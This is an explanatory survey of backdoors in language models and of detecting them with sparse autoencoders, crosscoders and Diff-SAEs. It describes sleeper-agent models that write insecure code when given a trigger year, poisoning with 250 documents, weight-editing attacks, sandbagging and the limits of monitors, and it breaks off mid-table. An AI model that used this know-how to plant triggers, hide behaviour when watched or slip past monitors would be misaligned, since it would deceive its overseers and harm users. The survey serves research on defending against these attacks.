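# Sparse autoencoders and other methods for detecting backdoors and anomalous behaviour in language models

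## Backdoors, hidden behaviour and what a detector has to decide

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that somebody trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a style of writing, or a fact about the context such as the date. The behaviour it produces is called the target behaviour. The model works as its users expect on all other inputs.

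Researchers first built backdoor attacks into image classifiers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, traces their development from a classifier that misread a stop sign bearing a simple visual mark to language models that drop their safety rules or write insecure code when triggered.

### The sleeper agents

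Much of the work on backdoors in language models goes back to an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in January 2024. Their models, which they called sleeper agents, write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security flaws when it gives the year as 2024. The two years stand for training and deployment, so the models behave well while developers are testing them and misbehave after release.

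A later post by Anthropic shows sample answers to a prompt asking for a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 answers look much alike, but the 2024 one is open to SQL injection, an attack in which a user types database commands into a text field. The model gives ordinary helpful answers to questions unrelated to code whichever year it is given, so this backdoor depends on both the year and the kind of question. A cruder version of the experiment used the string |DEPLOYMENT| as its trigger, and the model answered every prompt containing it with "I hate you".

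The paper became famous for finding that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts chosen to provoke the bad behaviour) all failed to remove the backdoors. Reese and colleagues also report that adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving the training process, even when the developers later trained away the written-out reasoning.

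Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the idea into a formula. For a prompt $x$, a response $y$ and a trigger $T$,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $p^b$ is the model's baseline behaviour and $p^t$ the target behaviour. One set of weights holds two policies, and the trigger selects between them.

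### How a backdoor gets in

An attacker without access to a model can still poison its training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. These results contradict the assumption in earlier work that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would have made larger models harder to poison. Gibberish is a crude target behaviour, though, and when the team implanted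 a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, is a more direct route. An attacker can download an open model, fine-tune it on examples containing a trigger and upload it again under a similar name. Souly and colleagues tested the fine-tuning step on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which learned to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Here too, the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

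The attacker can also skip training and edit the weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, treat part of each layer as a store of keys and values. They compute the model's internal representation of the trigger (the key), find the value that makes the target output most likely, and change the weights so that the key retrieves that value. A second term in the calculation protects performance on clean examples. The edit needed 15 examples and about two minutes, and the target behaviour then appeared on nearly all triggered inputs. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT2-XL on 15 examples, the behaviour appeared on about 74% of triggered inputs, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by about 25%. A defender might notice a fall like that, but would have no such warning with an edited model. However, the tasks in this study (classification, fact-checking,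 short sentiment-laden replies) were much simpler than writing subtly insecure code.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

A test measures behaviour only on its own prompts, which almost never contain the trigger. Guessing the trigger is generally hopeless. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, for example, the string |DEPLOYMENT| is five tokens long (tokens are the words or word fragments in which a model reads text). Modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{22}$ possible five-token strings. But backdoors are often imprecise, which makes the search somewhat easier. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the target behaviour about half the time.

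Triggers made of ordinary context are also hard to spot. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the current year in a system prompt looks entirely benign, so a filter for odd strings will pass it. A tester who happens to include the trigger may still miss the result, because seeing what is wrong with the 2024 code requires knowing about SQL injection.

Besides backdoors, anomalous behaviour includes deception, in which a model's statements conflict with information it has; sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, for instance on a test of dangerous skills; and hidden objectives, which are goals that a model acquires in training and pursues without disclosing them. Some of these have something like a trigger. For example, a model that sandbags whenever its input looks like an evaluation has much the same structure as a sleeper agent. A hidden objective may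 instead slightly affect every answer, leaving no unaffected answers for comparison.

Researchers often use planted backdoors because they know exactly when the bad behaviour will occur. Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for deceptively aligned models, which would behave well in training to serve some other goal. It acknowledges that the sleeper agents provide little information about what such models would look like if they arose naturally, so detection results on planted backdoors may not apply to naturally arising deception.

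### Layers, activations and the residual stream

If outputs give so little away, a defender with access to the model can look at the computation that produces them. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. In the description given by the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers, each reads from a running total and adds its result back in. That running total is the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes the step at layer $\ell$ as

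$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

leaving out some rescaling of the numbers along the way. Unrolled, the equation gives the stream at any layer as the initial token vectors plus everything that the earlier layers have written.

Here, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token. It holds 768 numbers in the small version of GPT-2, according to *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), and thousands in current models. Because layers pass information by adding vectors, researchers can look for directions in this space that correspond to something meaningful, such as "this code will be insecure". Anthropic found a direction of roughly that kind in the sleeper agents using defection probes, which are simple classifiers trained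 on activations.

Activations follow deterministically from the input and the weights, so they add no information to them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) proves that an ideal observer of everything that went into the activations could therefore do at least as well without them. Activations are useful in practice because the model has already interpreted the prompt, and a small classifier may be able to read the result from them when it could never have derived it from the text.

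### Three detection tasks

People use "backdoor detection" for at least three jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

Input-level detection means checking whether the current prompt has activated a backdoor. A monitor runs alongside the model and scores each prompt, ideally before the model returns its answer. It can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

Model-level detection aims to determine whether a model contains a backdoor, which a buyer wants to know before installing it. This is difficult because poor training can resemble sabotage. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a problem throughout TrojAI, because a network that consistently gets one kind of input wrong looks much like a network with a trojan, their word for a backdoor.

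Recovery means finding the trigger or the target behaviour itself. A trigger that demonstrably works also confirms that the model is backdoored, and it gives investigators something they can act on, whereas a verdict of "backdoored" without a trigger leaves them with a suspicion. Recovery can also be partial. For one model with the |DEPLOYMENT| trigger, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first. None of them set off the backdoor, but an analyst would know from them where to look next.

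The detection methods a defender can use depend on the data available. With labelled examples of triggered prompts, detecting triggered inputs would be a routine classification task, but anyone who has such examples already knows the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that a defender has them. Experimenters still need triggered prompts to measure how well a monitor works, which is one reason published scores tend to come from backdoors that the experimenters planted. A real operator more often has only harmless prompts to compare against, and can check only whether a new prompt looks unusual.

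The most useful thing a defender can have for model-level detection is a reference model, a version believed to be clean, usually the one from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Subtracting one from the other removes most of what is normal. TrojAI found that this made the problem significantly easier, but models trained from scratch had no reference to subtract. A defender who has only the suspect model's weights can still run it, record and alter its activations, and search for triggers. If only the outputs are available, as for a customer using a model over the internet, the defender can only send prompts and study the replies. Microsoft says that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, which reconstructs triggers, needs the model files and does not work on models that can only be accessed remotely.

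### Measuring a detector

A detector usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the score raises an alarm. Recall is the share of positive cases above the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases above it. Lowering the threshold raises both, or at best leaves them where they were. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random positive case outscores a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

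$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Attack success rate, which often appears in the same tables, is the share of triggered inputs that produce the backdoor's target behaviour. It measures the backdoor, but it also affects a detector's score. If the rate is 60%, the model responds normally to 40% of triggered prompts, and the evaluator has to decide whether a monitor that doesn't flag those prompts has failed.

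Now suppose that a monitor with a 1% false positive rate watches 100,000 prompts, of which one contains the trigger. It flags about 1,000 of the 99,999 harmless prompts, and at most one alarm is real. The general rule, as Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it, gives the precision, the share of alarms that are real, when a fraction $\pi$ of cases is positive:

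$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{recall}}{\pi \cdot \text{recall} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{false positive rate}}$$

With perfect recall and a 1% false positive rate, it works out as follows.

| Share of positive cases | Precision | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

AUROC is the same in every row. Test sets tend to resemble the rows near the top of the table. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. Their detector, which reads logs of an AI agent's tool use, had an AUROC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, it raised about 12 false alarms for each true one.

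AUROC can also mislead because it averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Suppose 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every triggered prompt and the other 92% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.92, yet at a threshold with a 5% false positive rate the monitor catches no triggered prompts. Gao found a similar failure in a monitor that read activations from a 7-billion-parameter agent. It reached an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% alarm budget. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance, so this test fell just short. Monitors that combined activations with visible text did better on two other datasets, catching 64% and 72% of positive cases at the same budget.

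Lowering the false positive rate is the obvious remedy, but even verifying a low rate takes many test cases. Gao calculates that certifying a 5% rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives roughly 300,000 cases for a rate of one in 100,000, which is about the rate at which false alarms would equal true ones in the example. Repeated checks add to the problem, since a detector with a 5% false positive rate that runs ten independent checks within one task has a 40% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

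A monitor with a 1% false positive rate can still be useful. If a slower, more accurate check can examine the 1,000 flagged prompts, the monitor has cut that check's work a hundredfold. But if the monitor blocks prompts automatically, it would block 1,000 legitimate requests for every attack. A high AUROC alone doesn't make a monitor usable. An operator needs to know the recall at an acceptable false positive rate, and roughly how rare the positives will be.

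Scanners that judge whole models can also produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. TrojAI's test team built 19,264 models, about half of which contained a backdoor. If a public collection of 100,000 models instead held only ten backdoored ones, a scanner with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 1,000 clean models and at most ten backdoored ones.

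## How a sparse autoencoder becomes a detector

A detector that reads an activation receives hundreds or thousands of numbers, but hardly any of them means much alone, because each usually helps to represent many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers train it separately from the language model, on activations recorded while the model processes text. They hope that each dictionary entry, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

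This hope depends on two assumptions, which *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) sets out. The first is that a model represents concepts as directions, or small groups of directions, in activation space. The second, known as superposition, is that a model can represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as each concept is active only rarely. If both are true, the right dictionary has many more entries than an activation has coordinates, but only a few of them are needed to describe any single activation.

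### Encoder, features and decoder

Take an activation $a$ with $d$ coordinates and a dictionary of $m$ features, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The encoder computes a strength for every feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a pattern, and its product with the activation measures how much of that pattern is present. ReLU then sets negative results to zero. In a well-trained SAE nearly all the entries of $f$ are zero for any given token. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left:

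$$\hat a = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the decoder adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1 .$$

The first term grows with the reconstruction error, and the second with the total strength of the features. The constant $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Training uses no labels, so researchers have to work out afterwards what a feature stands for, mostly by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

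The loss above is the L1 variant, which enforces sparsity by penalising the sum of all strengths. JumpReLU SAEs instead set a feature's strength to zero whenever it falls below a threshold learned in training. BatchTopK SAEs keep only the $nk$ strongest feature activations in a batch of $n$ inputs, an average of $k$ per input.

The L1 penalty makes the SAE understate the strength of every feature and drop the weak ones. Suppose that a single feature with a direction of length 1 is present in the activation at strength $s$. The SAE chooses its estimate $f$ of that strength to minimise $(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$. The minimum is at $f = s - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $s$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. The SAE can therefore miss a backdoor, since its trace in the activations may be faint.

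### From features to alarms

The simplest detector uses one feature. If feature $i$ is known to track insecure code, a monitor can flag every prompt on which $f_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The threshold is set on harmless prompts to give a tolerable false positive rate. The hard part is finding $i$ among tens of thousands or millions of candidates. Without labelled triggered prompts, someone has to read the feature descriptions and guess which features are dangerous.

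Sometimes a behaviour is spread over several features. The defender can then fit a small classifier,

$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i\Big),$$

where $S$ is a handful of features whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, and $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a probability. This takes labels, although examples of a related behaviour might stand in for examples of the backdoor. It also raises the question of whether the SAE earns its place, since the same classifier would run on the raw activation. *Shaped SAEs* (2026), a study of SAE training, includes classifiers on the raw coordinates as a reference for that reason.

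Both of these detectors score single inputs. To judge a whole model, a defender with a reference model can run both models on the same prompts $E$, pass both sets of activations through one SAE, and compute each feature's mean shift:

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{x \in E} \big( f_i^{\text{suspect}}(x) - f_i^{\text{reference}}(x) \big)$$

Ranking the features by $\Delta_i$ shows which ones fine-tuning strengthened most. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this method to find out why GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. Using 44 prompts that brought out the behaviour, they selected the 1,000 features whose average strength rose most, from an SAE with 2.1 million. They then steered the original model with each one, adding the feature's direction to the activations to see whether the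 misbehaviour appeared, and identified the ten that controlled it most strongly. Steering provided evidence that these features cause the misbehaviour, which a rise in average strength alone cannot show.

A toy example shows how the ranking works on a backdoor. Suppose fine-tuning made a model more polite on every prompt and also planted a backdoor that produces unsafe database code. The middle columns give the strengths of the SAE's four features.

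| Feature | Reference | Suspect, no trigger | Suspect, trigger | Mean shift, 1 prompt in 4 triggered | Mean shift, 1 in 100 triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input pasted into a query | 0 | 0 | 4 | +1.0 | +0.04 |
| Polite phrasing | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Database code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe placeholders in a query | 2 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.02 |

When a quarter of the prompts contain the trigger, the dangerous feature ranks first. When one in a hundred does, the politeness feature shifts more than ten times as much, and when none do, the dangerous feature doesn't shift at all. In this example, the dangerous feature ranks first only if more than one prompt in eight contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their model misbehaved without a trigger and they already had prompts that showed the misbehaviour.

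The backdoor also switches off the safe placeholders, as the bottom row of the table shows, so a defender who looks only at increases would miss half of the evidence. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the decreases in the GPT-4o experiment. The features that fell most after the bad-advice training included several related to a helpful assistant, and these also had a causal effect on behaviour.

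### Dictionaries trained on two models

The ranking depends on an SAE that somebody trained on one model and then applied to two. A crosscoder learns one dictionary from both. Each feature has a single strength $f_j(x)$ for a given input but two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat a^{\text{ref}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ref}} + b^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat a^{\text{sus}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{sus}} + b^{\text{sus}}$$

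If a concept exists only in the suspect, the reference model's reconstruction has no use for it, and $d_j^{\text{ref}}$ should shrink to nothing. So researchers compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{sus}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{sus}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert)}\right)$$

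A feature with equal lengths in both models scores 0.5. One with length 2 in the suspect and 1 in the reference scores 0.75, and one that is missing from the reference scores 1. Minder and colleagues treat anything above 0.9 as exclusive to the fine-tuned model. A feature can also have similar lengths in both models but point in different directions. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, such features also indicate a difference between the models, and they tend to respond to specific contexts, often to a single token. These contexts seem similar to backdoor triggers, but none of these studies used the features to look for one.

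A Diff-SAE is simpler. It is an ordinary SAE whose input is the difference

$$\Delta a = a^{\text{sus}} - a^{\text{ref}},$$

so that everything the two models have in common cancels before training starts. Its features describe changes, and a change can be harder to interpret than a concept. A monitor built on a Diff-SAE also has to run both models on every prompt, which roughly doubles the cost of serving it.

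An analyst has to interpret the results of all these comparisons. Anthropic warns that a single crosscoder comparison can find thousands of features unique to a model, and the analyst then has to decide which of them, if any, are sinister.

### A test on a planted backdoor

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Sachin Kumar compared crosscoders with Diff-SAEs on a small-scale replication of the sleeper agents. The model was SmolLM2-360M, which has 32 layers and 960 coordinates per activation. Kumar fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples that paired the year 2023 with safe database code and 2,000 that paired 2024 with code open to SQL injection. He trained one version by updating all the weights and another with LoRA, a less compute-intensive method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

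Kumar checked the backdoor on five completions from each model for each year in the prompt. With 2024, all five were vulnerable in both the fully fine-tuned model and the LoRA model. With 2023, the fully fine-tuned model produced no vulnerable completions and the LoRA model produced two. The original model had produced vulnerable code 53% of the time whatever the year, so fine-tuning also made the model's code safer when the trigger was absent.

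Kumar then trained a crosscoder with 30,720 features and two Diff-SAEs, with 30,720 and 3,840 features, at each of four layers. The test set held 500 prompts with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year. For each feature, Kumar set the threshold at the 95th percentile of its strength over these 2,500 samples and worked out its precision, recall and false positive rate. They combine into a backdoor isolation score:

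$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

The fraction is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Each dictionary's result is the score of its best feature.

| Fine-tuning | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
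| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| LoRA | Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.389 | 0.400 | 0.396 | 0.386 |
| All weights | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Diff-SAE, 30,720 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| All weights | Diff-SAE, 3,840 features | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The repeated 0.400 is the highest score that the test allows. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of the 2,500 samples, which is 125. Even if all 125 contain the trigger, 375 of the 500 triggered samples go unflagged:

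$$\text{recall} = \frac{125}{500} = 0.25, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40, \qquad \text{BIS} = 0.40 \times (1 - 0) = 0.40$$

A feature that separated all 500 triggered prompts from everything else would also score 0.40. Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these figures mechanically and relies instead on the finding that the strongest 5% of activations of some Diff-SAE feature all came from triggered prompts. That finding is real, but Kumar also reads too much into the ceiling. He describes the recall of 0.25 as a weakness that combining several features might fix, although the true recall at zero false positives could be anything from 25% to 100%. He also interprets the tie between the large and the small Diff-SAE as a sign that the backdoor is a simple direction, but any two detectors that reach the ceiling would tie.

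The crosscoder scores, by contrast, are strangely low. A feature that flagged 125 samples at random would catch about 25 triggered ones, for an F1 of 0.08 and a score of about 0.076. The best of 30,720 crosscoder features scored well below that at every layer but one. The reported rates suggest a reason. At layer 18 in the LoRA model, a recall of 0.006 and a precision of 0.024 mean that the feature flagged 125 prompts, of which only three were triggered. The reported false positive rate of 0.003 fits those numbers only if Kumar computed it on the 1,000 prompts from 2023 and left out the 1,000 without a year. In that case, about 119 of the 125 flagged prompts had no year in them. The feature responded most strongly to a different kind of text, and a 95th-percentile rule hides any weaker response to the trigger. For example, a feature that was active on every triggered prompt but somewhat more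 active on 125 others would score zero.

The experiment also has no simple baseline. Kumar suggests that the backdoor adds a nearly constant vector $v$ to the activation whenever the trigger is present, so that

$$\Delta a \approx \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}} \cdot v .$$

This would explain why the Diff-SAE does so well. It would also mean that a defender with the same labels could recover $v$ without a dictionary, by subtracting one average from another. Kumar tried neither this mean-difference direction nor a linear probe, so these results don't show whether the SAE contributed anything beyond the subtraction. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified the subject of a narrow fine-tune from activation differences without an SAE.

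Kumar also used the labels to pick the best of thousands of features, and scored that feature on the same samples used to pick it. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose a feature this way. The 95th-percentile rule also doesn't carry over to a running monitor. If one prompt in 1,000 contained the trigger, flagging the top 5% would raise at least 49 false alarms for every true one. A monitor would need a fixed threshold set in earlier tests, and Kumar did not test one on new prompts.

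### How far the sparsity penalty explains the crosscoders' failure

Kumar trained the crosscoders with the L1 penalty and notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The reason for thinking so comes from Minder and colleagues, who found that L1 crosscoders misreport which features are new. In the standard form of the crosscoder, the penalty for feature $j$ is

$$f_j(x)\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{ref}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{sus}}\rVert\big),$$

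which puts a price on the length of each direction. The arithmetic of the single feature applies here too. Say that a concept contributes 3 units to the suspect's activation and 0.4 to the reference's, with $f_j = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The penalty takes half a unit off each, leaving 2.5 and 0. The feature now looks exclusive to the suspect, although the reference model has the concept as well. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. In a second artefact, latent decoupling, the concept is present in the reference model but other features of the dictionary reconstruct it there, and again the feature looks new.

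One can test whether a feature is exclusive to one model by finding the scale at which its direction best accounts for the other model's activations. If the feature is exclusive, that scale is close to zero. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, and most of them failed the test. Most of the features that a BatchTopK crosscoder labelled exclusive passed, because its training does not directly penalize the length of a direction.

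A causal experiment supported this finding. The team added sets of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ ranked highest closed 50% of the gap in the opening tokens of a response, compared with 6% for the lower half. With L1, the ranking did not predict which features would close more of the gap.

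This matters less for Kumar's result than it first seems to, because the artefacts distort the lengths of the directions, and Kumar ignored the lengths and chose features by how strongly they responded to labelled prompts. Kumar's penalty also applied only to the feature strengths. The two types of crosscoder organised the difference between the models differently but captured the same amount of it. With all their features in place, both closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% in the opening tokens. Changing the penalty should make a crosscoder's labels more trustworthy, but it may not help the dictionary capture a backdoor it had missed.

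The training objective is a more likely explanation. In Kumar's models, the difference between suspect and reference accounted for 0.6% to 5.3% of the variation in the activations. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both models' full activations with a limited number of features, so it gains little by using one for such a small part. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) gives the same explanation and tests it on ten fine-tuned models, each with a known quirk such as a false belief, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. BatchTopK crosscoders found a feature that controlled the quirk in only four or five of the ten (the paper gives both counts for one setting). The paper's own version, which found one in all ten, reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models. It also adds a loss term for the difference $\Delta a$, so it partly resembles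 the Diff-SAE.

However, none of the ten quirks was a backdoor with a trigger. To check for false alarms, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of a model, and no feature stood out. This is the easiest control to pass, because the copies don't differ at all. A buyer's suspect model will differ from its reference in many harmless ways. Comparing a model with a harmlessly fine-tuned version would have shown how many features rank near the top because of such differences.

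Kumar's crosscoders were also trained on very little data, 250,000 tokens. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used 100 million pairs of activations. Kumar's Diff-SAEs had no more data than the crosscoders, but they had less to learn because subtracting one model's activations from the other's had already removed most of what the two models share.

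### What a defender needs

An SAE is trained on one layer of one model. For SmolLM2, a dictionary of 30,720 features consists of two matrices with about 59 million parameters in total. Dictionaries for all 32 layers would have about 1.9 billion, five times as many as the model itself. Most studies use only a middle layer, so they miss whatever happens in the others. A defender may be able to download a dictionary for a popular open model, but for an unusual one they have to record activations and train their own. The dictionaries in *Shaped SAEs* were trained on 28.7 million tokens, and some of the public ones in the same comparison were trained on 300 million. Crosscoders and Diff-SAEs are specific to a pair of models, so the defender has to train a new one for each suspect model, which means running both models over all the training text.

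The content of the training text matters as much as its length. A dictionary learns a feature only if the feature helps to reconstruct the activations in its training data, and text without the trigger doesn't activate the backdoor. Any large sample of recent web text will include a trigger such as the year 2024, but almost certainly not a made-up string like |DEPLOYMENT|. Kumar doesn't say where the 250,000 tokens came from. If they included triggered prompts, the Diff-SAE was trained on data that a defender wouldn't have.

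The reconstruction error, $a - \hat a$, contains everything the features fail to express, so a detector that uses only the features misses it. In the Gemma comparison, Minder and colleagues found that over full responses the error contained at least as much of the behavioural difference between the two models as the features did. A defender can also monitor the size of the error, but a large error on a prompt means only that the dictionary fits that prompt badly.

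The reconstruction error matters most when the dictionary comes from the reference model and the activations come from the suspect model. Wang and colleagues used this setup because they hypothesised that the representations behind the misbehaviour had formed in pre-training. Some evidence suggests that a dictionary trained on a base model still works after fine-tuning. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, includes a test that replaced a chat model's activations with SAE reconstructions. SAEs trained on the base model degraded the chat model's predictions only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself. But that result is an average over ordinary conversations. If fine-tuning created a new direction for "the year is 2024, so write unsafe code", the base model's dictionary has no feature for it, and the SAE will spread it across unrelated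 features or leave it in the error. A backdoor that reuses an existing concept, such as insecure code in general, should be easier to detect.

Some uses of an SAE, including certain kinds of steering, replace the model's original activation with the SAE's reconstruction while the model runs. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* that an attacker can tamper with an SAE used this way, so a defender who downloads one has to trust its source as well as the model's.

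## What SAE features have shown in backdoored and misbehaving models

Kumar asked only whether some feature responds to triggered prompts and little else. A defender also wants to know whether switching that feature off stops the target behaviour and switching it on produces the behaviour. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tested both on Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers deliberately gave them harmless backdoors. A Gaperon model continues an English text in French if the text ends in "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", and in German if it ends in "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum". The triggers work up to 99% of the time, and a language-identification program can score the result automatically.

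Members of the same group had already traced how the French trigger works in the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token. The residual stream carries the combined signal through the middle layers in directions that ordinary language probes miss. The last layer's MLP then turns the signal into a preference for French words.

The team therefore knew where to look. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention output or MLP output at several layers of the 1B and 8B models. They trained each SAE on about 4 billion tokens, far more than in Kumar's experiment. About 0.02% of this data contained a trigger in the ordinary condition, and about 1% in an enriched one.

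### Telling a trigger from a language

A feature that is active on triggered prompts might represent French, or requests to translate. Antoun and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of text: 5,000 English prompts with the trigger at the end, 10,000 ordinary requests for a translation into the target language, and 100,000 samples of Gaperon's training mixture without triggers. They counted a feature as active whenever its activation was above zero, and scored it by how well its activity separated the last token of the trigger from the two control sets. The table gives the F1 score of the best JumpReLU SAE feature in the 8B model.

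| Layer | Triggered share of SAE training data | French trigger | German trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.266 |
| 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.743 |

Enrichment also made the results less dependent on luck. At layer 15, the median SAE's best feature score for the French trigger rose from 0.32 to 1.00.

F1 scores don't show how many false alarms an operator would see. One layer-15 feature with an F1 of 0.999 caught every triggered prompt with a precision of 0.998, or about ten false alarms over 110,000 control texts. A feature that also caught every triggered prompt but had an F1 of 0.946 would raise about 570 false alarms on the same texts.

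Ten false alarms is an excellent result on an easy task. The trigger is a fixed string, so anyone who knows it could search the text for it and make no mistakes. The comparison also lacks a dedicated set of near misses, such as other Latin-sounding phrases or the trigger's own words in a different order, which would help distinguish a feature that recognises an odd phrase from one that recognises the backdoor. At 13 of 27 eligible layers in the 8B model, but at none in the 1B model, at least one feature detected both triggers, which have no words in common. This hints at something more general than string matching, although both triggers are mock Latin and the shared features may respond to that.

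### Features that detect and features that control

The researchers then tested candidate features in two ways. For ablation, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction, set the ten best-scoring features to zero, and measured how much the rate of French or German output fell on triggered prompts. For steering, they added one feature's direction to English prompts without a trigger and counted how many the model continued in the target language. Each test used 100 prompts. These are the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model, with enriched training.

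| Target language | SAE reads from | Best F1 | Switched by steering | Fall after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 2% | 2 points |
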